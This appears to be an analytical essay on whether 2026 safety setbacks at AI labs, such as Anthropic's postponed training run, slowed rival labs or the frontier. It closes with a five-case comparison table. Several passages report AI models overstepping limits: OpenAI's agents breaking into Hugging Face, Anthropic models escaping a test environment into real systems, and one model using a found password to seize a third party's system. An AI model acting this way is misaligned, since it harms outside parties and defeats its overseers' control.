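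- It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.
- It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software with its own.
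- It is assessing whether major advances in its algorithms are safe, and whether people can still monitor the resulting models, before using them in training.

Moving those people could slow Anthropic more than the new start date does. Rojas describes the teams they are leaving as the ones dedicated to pushing the frontier. The six weeks end in January, but Amodei has not said when the staff will go back. However, cleaner training data and fewer security interruptions might save time later.

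Outsiders cannot verify the delay, so any estimate of its length relies on Anthropic's account. Embedded evaluators could in principle check it, but according to thezvi, the labs are protecting trade secrets and so have not given evaluators the full employee-like access that was promised.

Rivals also had reasons not to relax. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI carry out its AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. OpenAI's executives could read about that plan in the same document that lists the six-week delay among its risk factors. Anthropic had also kept releasing models, although it has since put general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

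OpenAI responded within hours. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes. Tech Trenches notes that they named no threshold, timetable or enforcer. As far as is publicly known, they did not postpone any training. The statement may have been ready before Amodei's essay appeared, since a company is unlikely to draft a position on superintelligence in a few hours.

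Google's usage rose after it released Neon on 18 November. Anthropic's delay is a poor explanation for the rise, because Anthropic had postponed a training run and its existing models were still on sale. Customers who moved to Google in November were comparing Neon with those models. The hold on new releases could eventually send some customers to Google, but it had barely begun.

The size of Google's gain is also uncertain. One figure that people cite covers a single day of spending on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. A few large customers running tests could distort one day's total, and developers often try a new model in its first weeks and then go back to the old one. A month of data would be much better but would still exclude the large contracts that companies sign directly with the labs.

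It is too early to judge the effect on the frontier. If the new Claude takes about eight months from the start of training to release, as Astra did, Anthropic has pushed its release back from roughly July 2027 to late August or September. Even then, the delay might not hold back the frontier, because Parekh's scoreboard showed Anthropic and OpenAI level in late November. If OpenAI releases something remarkable in the spring of 2027, people may say that it took advantage of the delay, but it will probably have begun training the model before the delay was public.

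### Did one lab's trouble cost the others time?

The best evidence that developers share the burden of a setback comes from Anthropic. It paused some of its reinforcement learning and suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it tests models. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing new features, and some pretraining researchers took on security work.

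These pauses resemble the internal reviews that the shared-cost argument predicts after a rival's accident, but Fortune reports that Anthropic began moving the engineers in April, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also had its own incidents. According to its prospectus, an error made with an outside partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems from inside it, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of a third party's system.

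Anthropic would have had to deal with those failures whatever happened at OpenAI. Krieger faced the same difficulty with similar drugs that failed at about the same time. OpenAI's break-in may still have sped up Anthropic's response. Anthropic first disclosed break-ins by its models on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the news could well have led it to search its old test records.

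Whatever their cause, the pauses were too small to show in Anthropic's results. The company described them on 31 August and released Fable 5.1 the next day. METR's assessment, which covered the same period, still found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. We can't tell whether OpenAI's accident influenced the decision, because we don't know when Meta made it. The delay was also a convenient example for Zuckerberg, who was arguing that companies can look after safety themselves. Meta was behind the leaders, so the delay would hardly have affected the frontier.

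Government action was broad but caused little delay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several labs, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, though the incident may have given investigators more to ask about. No lab has said that answering the investigators has delayed a model.

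Gan points out that the White House accord does not limit speed. If the summer's accidents led to the accord, the result for the industry so far was some paperwork and auditors' fees.

A consumer antitrust suit has put pressure on the labs from the opposite direction, with plaintiffs alleging that they agreed to slow down. The allegation is poor evidence of such an agreement. Three companies launched flagships within ten days of each other in November, which is some evidence against one, although a secret agreement about training would not necessarily affect release dates. The suit could still change how labs respond to each other's setbacks. A lab that matched a rival's pause would give the plaintiffs possible evidence, so its lawyers might prefer that it continue development, or at least keep careful records of why it stopped.

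Raising money became harder for some AI companies in the autumn, which could be a slower kind of harm shared across the field. Reuters reported in October that several companies that build or run data centres had postponed or withdrawn share sales (*Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The main causes were higher interest rates, falling share and bond prices at companies such as CoreWeave, and doubts about how long AI spending could last. Concern about AI safety also weighed on the sector, but Reuters did not blame it for the postponements.

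One of the delayed companies, Nscale, rents chips to Anthropic, so if Nscale runs short of money, that could eventually slow a frontier lab. But Nscale's delay was partly because it had to answer questions from the securities regulator. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, less than a month after telling investors about its escaped models and its postponed training run. Investors were evidently still willing to finance a lab soon after a setback.

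### The five cases compared

In this table, a rival's change in speed counts as a response only if the rival could have known about the setback in time to react to it.

| Setback | Share shift | Rival response | Field pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | Anthropic lost its lead among models on public sale, but its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter | No visible change in speed. OpenAI planned to limit one cybersecurity product in a similar way | No direct delay, because Anthropic had the model. The effect on imitators cannot be told |
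| Government suspends Fable 5, June | Probably small | Cannot be told. The White House also held back GPT-5.6 | No direct delay |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Probably toward OpenAI once Astra was out | Cannot be told. Anthropic paused some training but had its own reasons | Perhaps up to two weeks late |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Anthropic already had the best public model and may have kept that position longer. Customers' moves cannot be told | No sign that Google slowed. Whether it sped up cannot be told | Cannot be told, because OpenAI has not published how long the pause lasted |
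| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | None yet from the delay itself. Google's gain followed the release of Neon | A statement from OpenAI. Any change in training speed cannot be told | Cannot be told before the second half of 2027 |
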